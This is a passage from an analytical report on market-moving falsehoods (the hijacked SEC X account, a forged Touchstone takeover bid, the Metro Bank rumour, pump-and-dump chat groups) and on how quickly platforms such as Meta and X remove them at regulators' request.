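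According to The Block's figures, the rise, the fall and the start of the recovery all took place within 27 minutes. Someone who put $10,000 into Bitcoin at the peak price CoinDesk reported and sold at the low would have lost about $480. The nearly $90 million in CoinDesk's headline is the value of positions that exchanges forcibly closed when the price moved against traders who had bet with borrowed money. Exchanges closed bets on a fall as the price rose, then bets on a rise as it fell. Forced selling may explain why the price dropped well below where it had started.

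Gensler's denial was probably the main cause of the fall. With an earlier denial, fewer buyers would have lost money, but anyone who bought in the first few minutes still would have. Deleting the post about half an hour after publication prevented almost none of the trading losses.

X's moderators would have had little reason to doubt the post. It came from the SEC's own account and announced a widely expected decision, and Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the SEC approved the funds the next day in a split vote. Anyone could have checked the SEC's website, where the agency always publishes its decisions before posting about them on social media, but the traders who bought within seconds of the post evidently did not.

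### How the intruder got in

The attack relied on a SIM swap, in which a criminal persuades a phone company to move someone else's number to a new SIM card. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*, Eric Council Jr. printed a fake identity card and used it at an AT&T shop in Huntsville, Alabama, to get a SIM card for the phone number linked to the SEC's account. He then bought an iPhone at a nearby Apple store, put in the card and received the codes for resetting the account's password. He photographed a code for his co-conspirators, one of whom used it to get into the account. Council then returned the phone for cash.

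The SEC had made the hack easier by leaving its X account without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from an app. SEC staff had asked X to turn it off in July 2023 because they had trouble logging in, and nobody turned it back on until after the hack. Senators Wyden and Lummis asked the SEC's inspector general to investigate the lapse.

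Multi-factor authentication by text message would not have helped, because the code would have gone to Council's phone. In any case, InformationWeek's *MFA and Misinformation* notes that X had stopped offering text codes to non-paying users in March 2023. An authenticator app or a physical security key would probably have stopped the intruder, because neither depends on the phone number.

Police arrested Council in October 2024, nine months after the hack. He admitted receiving about $50,000, which was paid in Bitcoin, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*. He pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit aggravated identity theft and access device fraud. In May 2025 the court sentenced him to 14 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit the $50,000. In its two announcements, the department did not name the people who wrote the post or say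 whether they had traded on it.

### Why one response took minutes and the other took hours

| | Eli Lilly | SEC |
|---|---|---|
| False post | 1:36 p.m. | 4:11 p.m. |
| First public denial | 4:09 p.m., after 2 hours 33 minutes | 4:26 p.m., after 15 minutes |
| False post gone | After more than 6 hours | By about 4:42 p.m., after 31 minutes |
| Who removed it | Twitter | SEC staff |

The SEC was faster mainly because it did not need a platform's permission. Its press staff could post a correction from the chairman's account and delete the false post from the agency's own account. They asked X only to shut the intruder out, which was the last step completed. The intruder may still have been able to post for up to 48 minutes after the correction.

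Lilly had no control over the fake account and depended on Twitter to remove it. The company spent more than $100 million a year on television and digital advertising in the United States and had contacts at Twitter to call, so in effect it already had the privileged access that a takedown partnership is supposed to provide. That access did little good because half of Twitter's staff was gone.

Twitter's rules may also have slowed the post's removal. Sean had put the word "parody" in the account's profile, and maintains that this fully complied with the policy at the time. If so, Lilly was asking Twitter to remove a post that was false but arguably allowed. Even a well-staffed team would have had to weigh the paid badge and copied logo against the parody label. Twitter later changed its parody policy.

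The SEC's 15-minute response is probably close to the fastest a partner can manage, because the victim was the market regulator, knew the truth without asking anyone, and had a second official account ready. Even so, the price had already jumped by the time the SEC responded.

### Paid verification since 2022

The $8 tick clearly helped the fake Lilly account, and it made Bloomberg Feed look more credible during the Pentagon hoax. It played no role in the SEC case, where the intruder controlled a genuine government account. The fake Lilly account cost $8 and probably moved no prices, whereas the SEC conspirators paid about $50,000 for the SIM swap and moved Bitcoin by thousands of dollars. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but traders seem to react more to a real source than to a convincing copy.

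In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. One of its three findings was that X's verification tick deceives users. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that anyone could pay for "verified" status without meaningful checks on who they were. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission concluded this exposed users to more scams, including impersonation fraud.

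X has since changed its description of these accounts from "verified" to "premium" (BSS/AFP, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026), but anyone can still buy the tick. Samyn and Rossetti, in *Renting credibility* (2026) for the European consumer organisation BEUC, object that the tick kept its old appearance when its meaning changed. They see a greater danger in how X's algorithm treats accounts that have it, which a new label does not change.

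The fine may be overturned. X appealed in February 2026, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case at the EU's General Court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

### Reporting an impostor in 2026

Companies and public bodies can now report impersonation through several channels, which offer very different levels of service. Under X's *Report impersonation accounts*, a company or its authorised representative can file a report without an X account, and anyone else can flag a fake from its profile page. If X agrees that the account breaks its rules on deceptive identities, it suspends the account or tells the owner to change it. Telling the owner to change the account leaves it running, which would be a poor result if it had just published a forged profit warning.

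Facebook also accepts reports from people without an account, according to advice on social media scams from AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Users choose from options such as "Fake account" or "Pretending to be someone". These options are better suited to a person whose photos have been copied than to a listed company that needs an answer before trading opens.

X sells companies a subscription with a gold tick, tools against impersonation and faster human support, according to TechCrunch's *X splits Verified Organizations into 'Premium Business' and 'Premium Organizations'*. Governments and multilateral organisations have a separate tier with a grey tick. The company subscription resembles a takedown partnership in which the partner qualifies by paying. A small listed company, whose thinly traded shares are easier to move, has to decide whether protection is worth the fee.

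Few measured response times are available for impersonation reports. TBS Graduates' *What happens when a verified X account is hacked* summarises the security company Guardio's estimates for a related problem, recovering a hijacked X account. An owner who is still logged in can usually secure the account in one to two hours. If the attacker has changed the recovery details, it typically takes one to three days, and a formal request to X takes three to seven business days. High-profile and verified accounts can take two weeks or longer, because X often sends them for manual review. These are a vendor's estimates, but if they are roughly right, the accounts that can do the most damage to markets take the longest to recover.

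The SEC's intruder lost access at most 79 minutes after the false post, far quicker than most of Guardio's estimates but still too slow for Bitcoin traders. Unlike any outside partner, X could have known that someone had reset the password only minutes before the announcement. X could hold new posts from government and listed-company accounts for an hour after a reset, or until a second official confirms them. This would stop a hijacker before publication but would occasionally delay officials who had forgotten their password.

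## A forged takeover bid, a bank rumour and share-pumping groups

The falsehoods in the Pentagon, Lilly and SEC cases were public posts, so platforms had something to delete. Other schemes leave platforms very little to delete because the falsehoods spread by letter, by private message, or in chat groups whose members joined to hear them.

### A takeover bid sent by post

On 10 November 2026 Southwark Crown Court sentenced Christopher Woolcott, a 44-year-old from south-east London, for inventing a £154 million takeover of Touchstone Exploration. Touchstone is a Canadian oil and gas company that operates in Trinidad. Its shares trade in Toronto and on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies.

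Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reports that Woolcott bought almost £70,000 of Touchstone shares between May and November 2024, in his own name and those of his wife and son. He had debts, trouble with the tax authority and earlier losses on the same shares. If news of a bid at twice the market price had doubled the shares' value, he would have made around £70,000.

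He first wrote to the company as "Simon Jones" of Griffon Partners, a private equity firm that did not exist. He used an AOL address and said malware had disabled his work account. He then sent the offer with a forged letter from HSBC stating that the buyer had £217 million in an account and a £100 million credit facility, about twice what the bid required. A second letter carried the name of Marcus Allen, an invented solicitor at a real law firm.

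ChatGPT played a small part in this. Woolcott told investigators that he had used it for document templates and guidance. He took the logos from Google, made up the signatures, printed the letters and posted them from a stationer's shop in Blackheath, where he lived. The chatbot probably saved him from having to research what a proof-of-funds letter looks like, but it could not get a bank to confirm the letter.

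Touchstone's executives soon noticed inconsistencies, and the chief executive, Paul Baay, thought a cash offer at nearly double the share price was "too good to be true". *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* (Colliander, 2026) recounts that Baay still agreed to meet the buyer's representative at the May Fair Hotel in London. Woolcott turned up as "Greg Thomas", put on a Boston accent and said his client was skiing in Switzerland. He pressed for the board to announce the bid. He had also joined a group of Touchstone investors on Discord, where he planned to leak it.

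The market almost certainly never saw the forged bid. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, describes in *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences* what Woolcott stood to gain "had the fake takeover bid been announced to the market". The planned Discord leak seems never to have happened. Even a fast takedown partnership would therefore have had nothing to report.

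The FCA opened a criminal investigation in March 2025. Investigators traced three phone numbers, each belonging to a different invented person, to one handset. They also had share-dealing data, receipts and CCTV footage. A parking payment put Woolcott's car near the shop that had posted the letters, and Baay picked him out at an identification procedure. He pleaded guilty in September 2026 to one count of fraud and three of making a false instrument (forging a document).

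The FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026) reports that the man was sentenced to two years in prison, suspended for two years, so he stays out of prison unless he reoffends or breaks the court's conditions. Colliander reports that he was also given 200 hours of unpaid work and ordered to pay just over £4,600 in costs.

### Fake bids that got out

Unlike Woolcott's letters, a press release from the property investor Jonathan Larmore moved a share price. In November 2023 he announced a fake offer for shares in the office company WeWork at many times their price, and they more than doubled in after-hours trading. Larmore had bought options that would pay out if the shares rose that day, but the newswire published his release after the options had expired, so he made nothing. He was still sentenced to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's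 Office, Southern District of New York's *Former Real Estate CEO Sentenced To Five Years In Prison*.

Raymond reported for Reuters that Scott Murray bought about 300,000 shares in the picture agency Getty Images and then launched a fake $4 billion bid for it. He received a 10-month sentence.

A newswire's staff see a release before anyone can trade on it. In Larmore's case, an accidental delay of roughly an hour did more to spoil the fraud than any later removal could have. A newswire that routinely telephoned the supposed bidder's bank before publishing a takeover offer would delay some honest releases, but takeovers take months, so an extra hour matters little. Unlike a platform's check, the newswire's comes before publication, so it can protect even the fastest traders.

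The same applies to journalists. In 2013 the anti-coal activist Jonathan Moylan emailed a forged press release, with ANZ Bank's logo on it, claiming that the bank had withdrawn a A$1.2 billion loan from the mining company Whitehaven Coal. Many news outlets reported it as genuine, and World Coal's *Suspended sentence for anti-coal activist* puts the temporary fall in the company's value at A$300 million. Generative AI makes such forgeries easier to produce and better written, but Moylan deceived these outlets without it, a decade before ChatGPT.

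AI may matter more in deceiving people privately. According to Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers*, US prosecutors charged three men in November 2026 with cheating companies out of $129 million by using AI to pose as executives and British lawyers. The alleged aim was to take money directly from companies, not to move a share price. But the sum is well over a thousand times what Woolcott hoped to gain, and there is no sign that the alleged fraud depended on a public post.

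### The Metro Bank rumour, May 2019

WhatsApp messages about Metro Bank reached far more people than Woolcott's letters and were almost as hard for a platform to remove. In January 2019 the young British bank had admitted understating the risk of some of its commercial property loans. Its shares had lost more than a third of their value in a day, and it was trying to raise £350 million from investors.

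In the second week of May, messages spread on WhatsApp, apparently mostly in west London, warning that the bank was about to collapse and telling people to empty their accounts and safe deposit boxes. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 May, customers queued at branches to do so. Other people posted photographs of the queues on Twitter, where the bank replied that the rumours were false and that customers had no reason to worry. On the Monday, its shares fell by roughly a tenth. By the end of the week it had raised £375 million, more than it had asked for, and the shares rallied.

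WhatsApp could have done very little. It encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them, and sees the text only if a recipient reports it. Metro Bank could have sent a screenshot as notice, but that would not have shown which of the many private chats contained the message. The photographs of the queues were public and probably more alarming than the messages, but they were true, so no platform had grounds to remove them.

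WhatsApp can also limit forwarding. From January 2019 users could forward a message to at most five chats at a time, so the Metro Bank rumour spread with that limit already in place. In April 2020 WhatsApp cut the limit to one chat for messages that had already been forwarded many times, and reported a 70% drop in such messages. Forwarding limits have the advantage that nobody has to check first whether a message is true, but for the same reason they slow accurate warnings just as much.

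Emptying a bank account because of a WhatsApp message can be sensible, for reasons the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out in 1983. A bank promises to repay depositors on demand but lends out most of their money for years, so it can't repay everyone at once. Even someone who is sure that the rumour is false does better by withdrawing first if they expect other customers to believe it.

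Deposit insurance removes that reason for most customers. In 2019 the UK's scheme guaranteed £85,000 per person at each bank, and the limit is now £120,000. The contents of a safe deposit box belong to the customer whatever happens to the bank. A Metro Bank customer with £5,000 in savings and some jewellery in a box therefore had very little to fear from a collapse, apart from delay. Telling customers they were insured was more useful than telling them the rumour was false, because the insurance holds even if a bank is in trouble, and a failing bank would probably deny the rumour too.

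Metro Bank's deposits fell from £15.7 billion to £13.7 billion in the first half of 2019, but it is unclear how much of the fall the rumour caused. The loan error had unsettled large business customers months before the messages, and those customers probably account for most of the fall.

Bulgaria had a more serious case in June 2014. Another large bank had just failed when anonymous emails and text messages claimed that First Investment Bank was next. Customers withdrew about 800 million leva, roughly €400 million, in a single day. The government arranged a credit line of 3.3 billion leva, about four times the day's withdrawals, and the run stopped. Insured depositors and a bank with plenty of cash can withstand a rumour even if nobody deletes it.

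### A poll about AI-made bank rumours

In February 2025 the British research group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study of what AI could add to such rumours. They used AI to make false news stories and memes suggesting that a bank's customers might lose their money, and showed samples to about 500 people in the UK. About a third said they would be extremely likely to move their money after seeing such material, and another 27% said they would be somewhat likely to.

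The study then estimated that £10 spent on social media ads to spread the material could move up to £1 million of deposits. It based this on average balances, the price of ads and a guess at how many people would see them.

The poll does show that the material was believable enough to worry people who had just read it and were being questioned by a researcher, but it shows less about what they would do the next day. Moving a bank account takes effort, and most people would hear a denial or ask somebody first. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and found that a medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. Those experiments were mostly about things like health and exercise, and panic about money could make the gap between intention and behaviour wider or narrower.

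The £1 million figure is probably much too high for a bank of Metro Bank's size, based on a rough calculation. If ads cost £5 per thousand views, £10 buys 2,000 views. If a typical customer holds £10,000, moving £1 million takes 100 customers. But Metro Bank had about 1.7 million accounts in 2019, in a country of some 53 million adults, so only about 64 of 2,000 randomly chosen viewers would have banked there. Even if all 64 moved their full balances, the total would be £640,000. Better targeting or free sharing could raise that total.

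Now suppose, more realistically, that 1% of the customers who see the ad act on it. Each £10 of advertising then moves about £6,400, which is still cheap, but the bank has a limited number of customers. Showing the ad once to every adult in the country would cost about £265,000 and lead 17,000 customers to withdraw £170 million, a little over 1% of the bank's deposits. Most banks could pay that out without difficulty. The ads become dangerous if the withdrawals are visible enough to frighten other people, as the Metro Bank queues were, and a poll of separate individuals can't measure that effect.

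Paid ads are also a much better target for a takedown partnership than WhatsApp messages. The platform knows who paid, can review an ad before it runs, and can stop it everywhere at once. If a campaign used ads to start a rumour that people then passed on privately, it would be vulnerable to takedowns only at the start.

### Share-pumping in chat groups

Share-pumpers use chat groups differently, as a case described by ASIC (2025), Australia's markets regulator, shows. Four people formed a private group on the messaging app Telegram, where they chose penny stocks, shares so cheap and thinly traded that a modest number of buyers can push up the price. They bought the chosen share themselves, to varying degrees, then announced it to two public Telegram groups, the "ASX Pump and Dump Group" and the "ASX Pump and Dump Channel" (ASX is the Australian stock exchange). Members rushed to buy, the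 price rose towards a target, and the organisers sold to them.

They did this nine times in about three weeks in September 2021. ASIC brought charges in July 2024, almost three years later. All four pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiracy to commit market rigging and to dealing with the proceeds of crime. A sentencing hearing was set for 19 December that year.

A moderator would have struggled to find anything false in the messages. The groups' names made their purpose clear, and a message to buy a certain share at a certain time need not contain any untrue statement. Members presumably hoped to sell to someone slower, and some of the losers were ordinary traders outside the groups who saw only a rising price. The offence lies in creating a misleading appearance of demand. Fact-checking would not help against such groups, but a platform could still ban them for organising a crime.

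The private group is even harder to reach, because its members had no reason to report one another and an outsider would not have known it existed. That leaves the public groups, which were easy to find.

ASIC did find such groups. During the pandemic it posted warnings in social media forums, telling members that they might be breaking the law. Posting a warning takes fewer resources than a takedown and is in some ways better, because it reached the people who were about to buy and did not need Telegram's agreement. ASIC's release doesn't show how many of them heeded the warnings.

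### Does a slower scheme leave more time?

Share-pumping schemes last for weeks, which seems to give platforms time to remove them, but the price spike after each announcement can be over very quickly. Anirudh Dhawan and Tālis Putniņš (2023), in *A New Wolf in Town?*, studied 355 cryptocurrency pumps organised through chat groups over about seven months. The pumps distorted prices by 65% on average, and prices typically peaked within minutes of the announcement. Penny stocks trade less frantically than cryptocurrencies and only during exchange hours, but removing a single "buy now" message an hour later would probably still have saved few of the Australian buyers.

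A platform has days to shut down a share-pumping group, compared with minutes to remove a single message. If the nine Australian announcements were evenly spaced, the third came about a week after the first. Shutting the public groups then would have deprived the remaining six announcements of their audience, at least until the organisers gathered a new one.

Emailed share tips worked more slowly than chat groups. In *Spam Works* (2007), Laura Frieder and Jonathan Zittrain matched a large sample of spam promoting penny stocks with trading records. An investor who bought on the day of heaviest promotion and sold two days after the campaign ended lost about 5.5% before fees. For the most heavily promoted shares, a spammer who bought the day before the campaign and sold on its heaviest day gained 4.29%. Blocking the emails on the first day would have prevented much of the investors' loss, and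 spam filters can do this without judging whether a tip is true.

Campaigns of paid articles last even longer. Rick Pearson, a financial writer, went undercover after promoters offered money for favourable articles about small companies on investment websites. The SEC took up the matter and in April 2017 announced charges against 27 people and companies. It alleged that more than 250 of the articles falsely stated that the writer had not been paid. One writer used his own name and at least nine pseudonyms, work that a language model would now make very easy.

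Shimon Kogan, Tobias Moskowitz and Marina Niessner (2023) used the articles from these investigations in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*. Paid articles increased trading by small investors and pushed up prices, mainly in small companies, whose shares few professionals follow. The effect developed over weeks and then faded, unlike the four-minute dip after the Pentagon image. The companies' own press releases and insiders' share dealings also tended to cluster around the articles, which suggests that some managers took part. Because the evidence is observational, the articles may not explain all of the gain. Promoters may have picked companies whose shares were likely to rise for a while anyway.

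On these timings, a website that removed a paid article within two or three days would have prevented a good part of the harm. But nobody was in a position to ask for removal, because the lie was about who had paid the writer, which readers could not see in the text. It took an undercover source and then subpoenas to establish the payment, and by the time the SEC acted, the price effects were years old. The harm developed more slowly, but detection was also slower and took up all the extra time.

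Kogan and colleagues also found that after the investigation became public, small investors traded less in response to all articles on these sites, including honest ones, and that the change was again larger for small companies. This is probably a healthy response to learning that some writers are paid, but it also harms honest small companies, whose news gets less attention.

### Who can stop these schemes

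Touchstone was protected by its chief executive's doubts about a good offer. Routine checks can serve the same purpose with little effort. An adviser can telephone HSBC on a number taken from the bank's own website and look up a solicitor in the profession's public register, which would not have listed "Marcus Allen" at the firm named on the letter. Every AIM company has to retain a nominated adviser, a firm that guides it on the market's rules, so it has somebody to ask. These checks work equally well on a letter that AI wrote perfectly, because they use sources independent of the letter.

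Disclosure rules are harder for a forger to get round, and Woolcott tried to use them. UK law requires listed companies to publish price-sensitive information promptly through an official channel. A company may keep a genuine takeover approach secret while it negotiates, but must announce it once it leaks. If Woolcott had leaked his bid on Discord and moved the price, Touchstone would have come under pressure to make a statement. It could have told investors that it had received an approach and could not verify the buyer, which would probably have ended the rally without any help from Discord. Woolcott wanted the board to confirm the bid through the same official channel, because that would have carried far more weight than anything he could post.

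Surveillance works well, though only after the event. Investment firms report nearly every share trade to the FCA by the end of the next working day, including the buyer's identity. After unusual activity in a share, the regulator can look up who bought beforehand. Even if a promoter uses a pseudonym on Telegram, the profit has to go into someone's account.

Prosecution comes much later. On 30 November 2026, a panel in British Columbia ordered four men and a company to pay C$4.9 million for pumping shares between 2017 and 2019 (BC Securities Commission, *BCSC imposes millions in penalties and market restrictions for pump-and-dump scheme*, 2026). They had hidden their control of two companies, issued misleading news releases and arranged promotional campaigns. In September 2026, a New York court sentenced a 71-year-old Toronto man to 27 months for his part in pumping more than a dozen penny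 stocks (Arsenych, *Toronto man sentenced in New York for multimillion-dollar ‘pump-and-dump’ stock scheme*, 2026). A penalty seven years later does not help the people who bought at the top. It may discourage other promoters, though someone who can pump a dozen stocks before being caught might reasonably think the risk worth taking.

Some share-pumping does pass through places that a platform can see and control. In July 2025 the FBI warned that complaints about one type of scheme had risen at least 300% on the previous year. Ads on social media impersonate well-known brokers or analysts and invite people into a private investment club on WhatsApp, where the organisers spend weeks building trust and then recommend a share that they already own. Once a victim has joined, the platform can help no more than it could help Metro Bank. But the ad is public, paid for and often plainly fraudulent,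 and the FCA asks Meta to remove material of this kind.

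## The UK regulator's removal requests to Meta

In the UK it is a crime to advertise an investment unless the FCA has authorised the advertiser or an authorised firm has approved the ad. This also applies to advertisers abroad whose ads can have an effect in the UK. But the FCA cannot force a platform to remove an illegal ad, as its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, explained in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee (FCA, 2025). It can prosecute the advertiser, but that may take years, so it usually publishes a warning on its website and asks platforms and domain name registrars to remove the material. In each request, it explains how the ad breaks the platform's own rules as well as UK law.

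Unauthorised ads should be easy for a takedown partnership to handle. They can run for weeks, and they are illegal even if true, so a moderator mainly has to look up the advertiser in the FCA's public register. If voluntary requests fail against these ads, they are unlikely to work on a forged profit warning.

At a conference in September 2025, Lucy Castledine, the FCA's director of consumer investments, described how the regulator searches for such ads. According to Good Money Guide's *Why the FCA cannot force social media networks to remove scam ads*, its software collects nearly half a million possible financial promotions a year and filters them for staff to review by hand. An outside agency sends the takedown requests and keeps following up, because some platforms are slow to respond.

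In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), from a session in June that year, Rathi told MPs that the FCA had asked for 20,000 promotions to be amended or withdrawn in the previous year, compared with 570 a few years earlier. Castledine attributes the 20,000 to firms that the FCA regulates and can therefore punish, so the figure reflects what the regulator achieves where it has legal power and is a poor guide to how platforms treat its requests.

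### Six weeks or under three days

In October 2024 the FCA ran a week of action against "finfluencers", social media personalities who promote investments. It interviewed 19 people under caution and issued 40 warnings, about 60% of which concerned people overseas. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), taken the following April, Castledine said that platforms act on "pretty much 100%" of requests but can take a long time. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had taken up to six weeks after the October warnings. Other platforms had been more responsive, though Castledine gave no times.

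The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, wrote to Meta on 3 June 2025 to ask why. According to City AM's *MPs demand answers from Meta on finfluencers complaints*, she also asked for the total number of days posts had stayed online after the FCA requested their removal. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Meta on delays to compliance reported by the FCA* (2025) summarises Meta's reply of 27 June. The table compares the two accounts.

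| | FCA | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Usual response time | Varies by platform, with Meta slower than others | A median of under three days for FCA reports, January 2024 to April 2025 |
| Longest delays | Up to six weeks after October 2024 | A delay to "a small number of reports", included in the median |
| Explanation | None offered | An "isolated incident", since put right |
| Prevention | Platforms mostly react to requests | Financial advertisers must prove they are registered with the FCA |

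According to *TSC* (2025), a note on the exchange by the law firm CMS, the committee sent Meta a second letter on 7 July complaining that the company had not answered its requests for data, and Meta replied in August.

Both accounts can be accurate, because a median is unaffected by how long the slowest cases take. Suppose the FCA sends Meta 100 reports, and Meta deals with 91 of them in one day each and the other nine in six weeks each. The median is one day, but the times for all 100 reports add up to 469 days, and the nine slow reports account for 378 of those, or about 81%. Meta's median could stay under three days even if almost half of the FCA's reports took six weeks.

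The October batch was also small. The FCA issued 2,329 warnings in 2025, and at that rate it would issue about 3,100 over the sixteen months that Meta's median covers. The forty October warnings are little more than 1% of that, so Meta's median would hardly have moved even if the company had left every report from the week of action untouched for six weeks.

Meta also wrote in its letter that 91% of responses to regulators' reports came within 48 hours, which is harder to interpret. If this figure described removal times for the FCA's reports, their median would be under two days, and Meta would presumably have given that number instead of "less than 3 days". The 91% probably includes other regulators' reports or counts first replies sent before any removal.

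The total that Hillier asked for would have been a better guide to harm than either figure, because an investment-scam ad can reach new victims every day it runs. In the earlier example, the ad's views are spread evenly over 60 days. If the FCA reports that ad after two days, removal three days after the report still prevents about 92% of its views, but removal six weeks after the report prevents only about 27%. Meta's usual speed is therefore good enough for this kind of ad, but its slowest removals lose most of the benefit of the FCA's report.

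Both calculations assume that the FCA spots the ad quickly. The regulator needs credible evidence of a breach before it issues a warning, and neither it nor Meta has published how long the ads had been running when warnings were issued.

### Accounts that return overnight

Even quick removal may not end a scam. Steve Smart, who runs enforcement at the FCA, told MPs about "lifeboating", in which a promoter sets up several accounts with very similar names and leaves some of them unused for a year or so. When a platform blocks one account, the promoter switches to the next. Castledine complained to the Treasury Committee that identical content had appeared on another account 12 hours after a removal, and told the September conference that this happened within 24 hours. If scams return that quickly, a three-day turnaround leaves them online most of the time.

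The FCA has to request the removal of each account separately, so its work grows with every copy, while making another copy takes the promoter almost no effort. Smart argued that since the FCA's staff can recognise a returning account, Meta should be able to do so first. That seems right for identical videos and near-identical names, which software can match without judging whether an investment is genuine. It is less obviously right when a promoter changes the script and the face each time, which AI tools make easy.

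One case Castledine described did involve AI. Scammers made a deepfake of the chief executive of an FCA-regulated firm and used it to invite people from social media into a WhatsApp group. Two or three firms had problems of this kind within a week and could not get a response from Meta. The FCA then intervened, and Meta eventually removed the material on at least one occasion.

This is only an undated anecdote, but it is some evidence that a partnership helps. The firms knew the videos were fake, as Eli Lilly knew about its impostor, but still needed a regulator to get Meta's attention. The removal came too late for anyone already in the WhatsApp group.

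### A thousand illegal ads in a week

In 2022 Meta voluntarily promised to accept financial ads in the UK only from FCA-authorised firms. The FCA later tested the promise by searching Meta's platforms for illegal ads for currency trading and contracts for difference. Contracts for difference are bets on price movements in which losses can far exceed the original stake. Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026) reports that the FCA found 1,052 such ads from unauthorised advertisers in a single week in November 2025.

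The regulator had already reported the advertisers behind about 590 of the ads (56%) to Meta. When it repeated the exercise for a week in December, a small number of repeat offenders were again behind most of the illegal ads, according to a person familiar with the FCA's work.

Meta told Reuters that it acts on the vast majority of reports within days and rejected any suggestion that it ignores the FCA. Its defence is compatible with the FCA's findings, because a platform can remove every ad within days of the FCA reporting it and still accept new ads from the same advertiser.

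The next count was larger but covered more than those two products. During an international week of action that began on 20 April 2026, the FCA (2026) asked social media platforms to take down 120 accounts. It identified 1,267 illegal ads in those accounts, all on Meta's platforms. The ads had reached at least 2,338,372 UK accounts, an average of about 1,850 per ad. Firms or individuals already on the FCA's public Warning List had placed 66% of the ads.

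It is hard to tell from these counts whether the problem is growing, because they cover different products and nobody outside Meta knows how many financial ads it carried in those weeks. The counts also don't separate AI-made ads from others. The share from repeat offenders is more informative, because it shows that Meta could have stopped more than half of the ads in each count by refusing advertisers the FCA had already named. Matching names would wrongly flag some honest firms, since scammers often borrow their names, but a second check would delay those firms only briefly.

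Over two weeks in July and August, the digital rights group Reset Tech collected 2,913 ads on Meta's platforms that mentioned Barclays, HSBC or Revolut. It judged 51.1% of them to be likely scams because they had at least three warning signs, such as impossible returns or fake endorsements. Meta called the criteria subjective and said that Reset Tech had not verified any of the ads as an actual scam. Warning signs are weaker evidence than the FCA's check of advertisers against a list of authorised firms.

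### What scam ads are worth to Meta

Meta earns money from an illegal ad until it removes the ad. According to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz reported on for Reuters in November 2025, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Investment scams were only part of that total, which also included ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products. Meta estimated in another document that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

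According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. It charged other suspected scammers higher prices to deter them. A 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is about 19 times as bad as letting a fraudulent one continue. That may be roughly true for Meta's revenue, since a wrongful ban loses a customer and a missed fraudster remains one. It is very unlikely to be true for the public, because an honest advertiser can appeal against a ban, while someone who has sent their savings to a fake broker may never get them back.

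Horwitz also reported that in the first half of 2025 the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take measures costing more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, about $135 million. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but according to an estimate in one document, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the greatest legal risk alone. If those estimates were right, paying the fines would have cost Meta less than losing the ads.

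Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads, and said the 0.15% figure was a projection, not a hard limit. Meta also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents include plans to reduce the share of revenue from such ads to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and lower after that. Meta was therefore trying to reduce scam ads, but gradually, and it considered what each reduction would cost.

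Checking every advertiser in advance would have prevented many of the FCA's requests, and revenue is a more plausible reason for Meta not doing so than for delaying removals. Removing 120 accounts would cost Meta almost nothing, and the documents do not show that anyone delayed an FCA request to protect revenue.

In a small experiment, a Reuters journalist created a Facebook ad promising returns of 10% a week, which would turn £100 into about £14,000 in a year, and tried to run it in Britain and Australia. As a scammer would, the journalist did not declare in either country that the ad was for financial services. Meta approved the ad in Britain without further checks, but blocked it in Australia and asked for proof of authorisation from the financial regulator. At the time, Meta faced no fine for scam ads in Britain, but could be fined up to A$50 million (about US$35 million) in Australia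 if it failed to detect them.

The test used one ad in each country, and Meta attributed the difference to improvements in its Australian process but did not describe them. The fine also looks small compared with $16 billion. But the test shows that Meta could recognise an undeclared investment ad when it applied its stricter process. Meta says it is looking for better safeguards that work globally, and that verified advertisers accounted for 70% of its worldwide ad revenue in 2025, up from 55% at the end of 2024.

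Martin Lewis, a British consumer campaigner, told Reuters that the economics have to change so that stopping scammers is worth the money. One way would be to make platforms share victims' losses. Rathi told the Treasury Committee that banks were right to complain that they and their customers bear the cost of fraud, but that successive governments had chosen not to charge technology companies.

### Legal duties that have not begun

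The Online Safety Act 2023 gives the UK a different way to change those incentives by allowing Ofcom, the communications regulator, to fine platforms up to 10% of their global revenue. This power has applied to illegal posts by users since March 2025, but the duties on paid-for scam ads are still not in force. In *Internet*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Clark (2025) explains that these duties cannot start until Ofcom publishes a register of the largest services and Parliament approves a final code of practice.

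Ofcom published the register on 30 June 2026, about a year later than expected. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* attributes the delay to a legal challenge by the foundation behind Wikipedia. Trethowans' *Online Safety and Digital Regulation in Action* lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X among the services with the most duties. In July Ofcom proposed a code on fraudulent advertising, and the consultation closed on 2 October. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the latest date for its final decisions, after which Parliament must approve the code. By then, the UK will have relied on Meta's voluntary promise for about five years.

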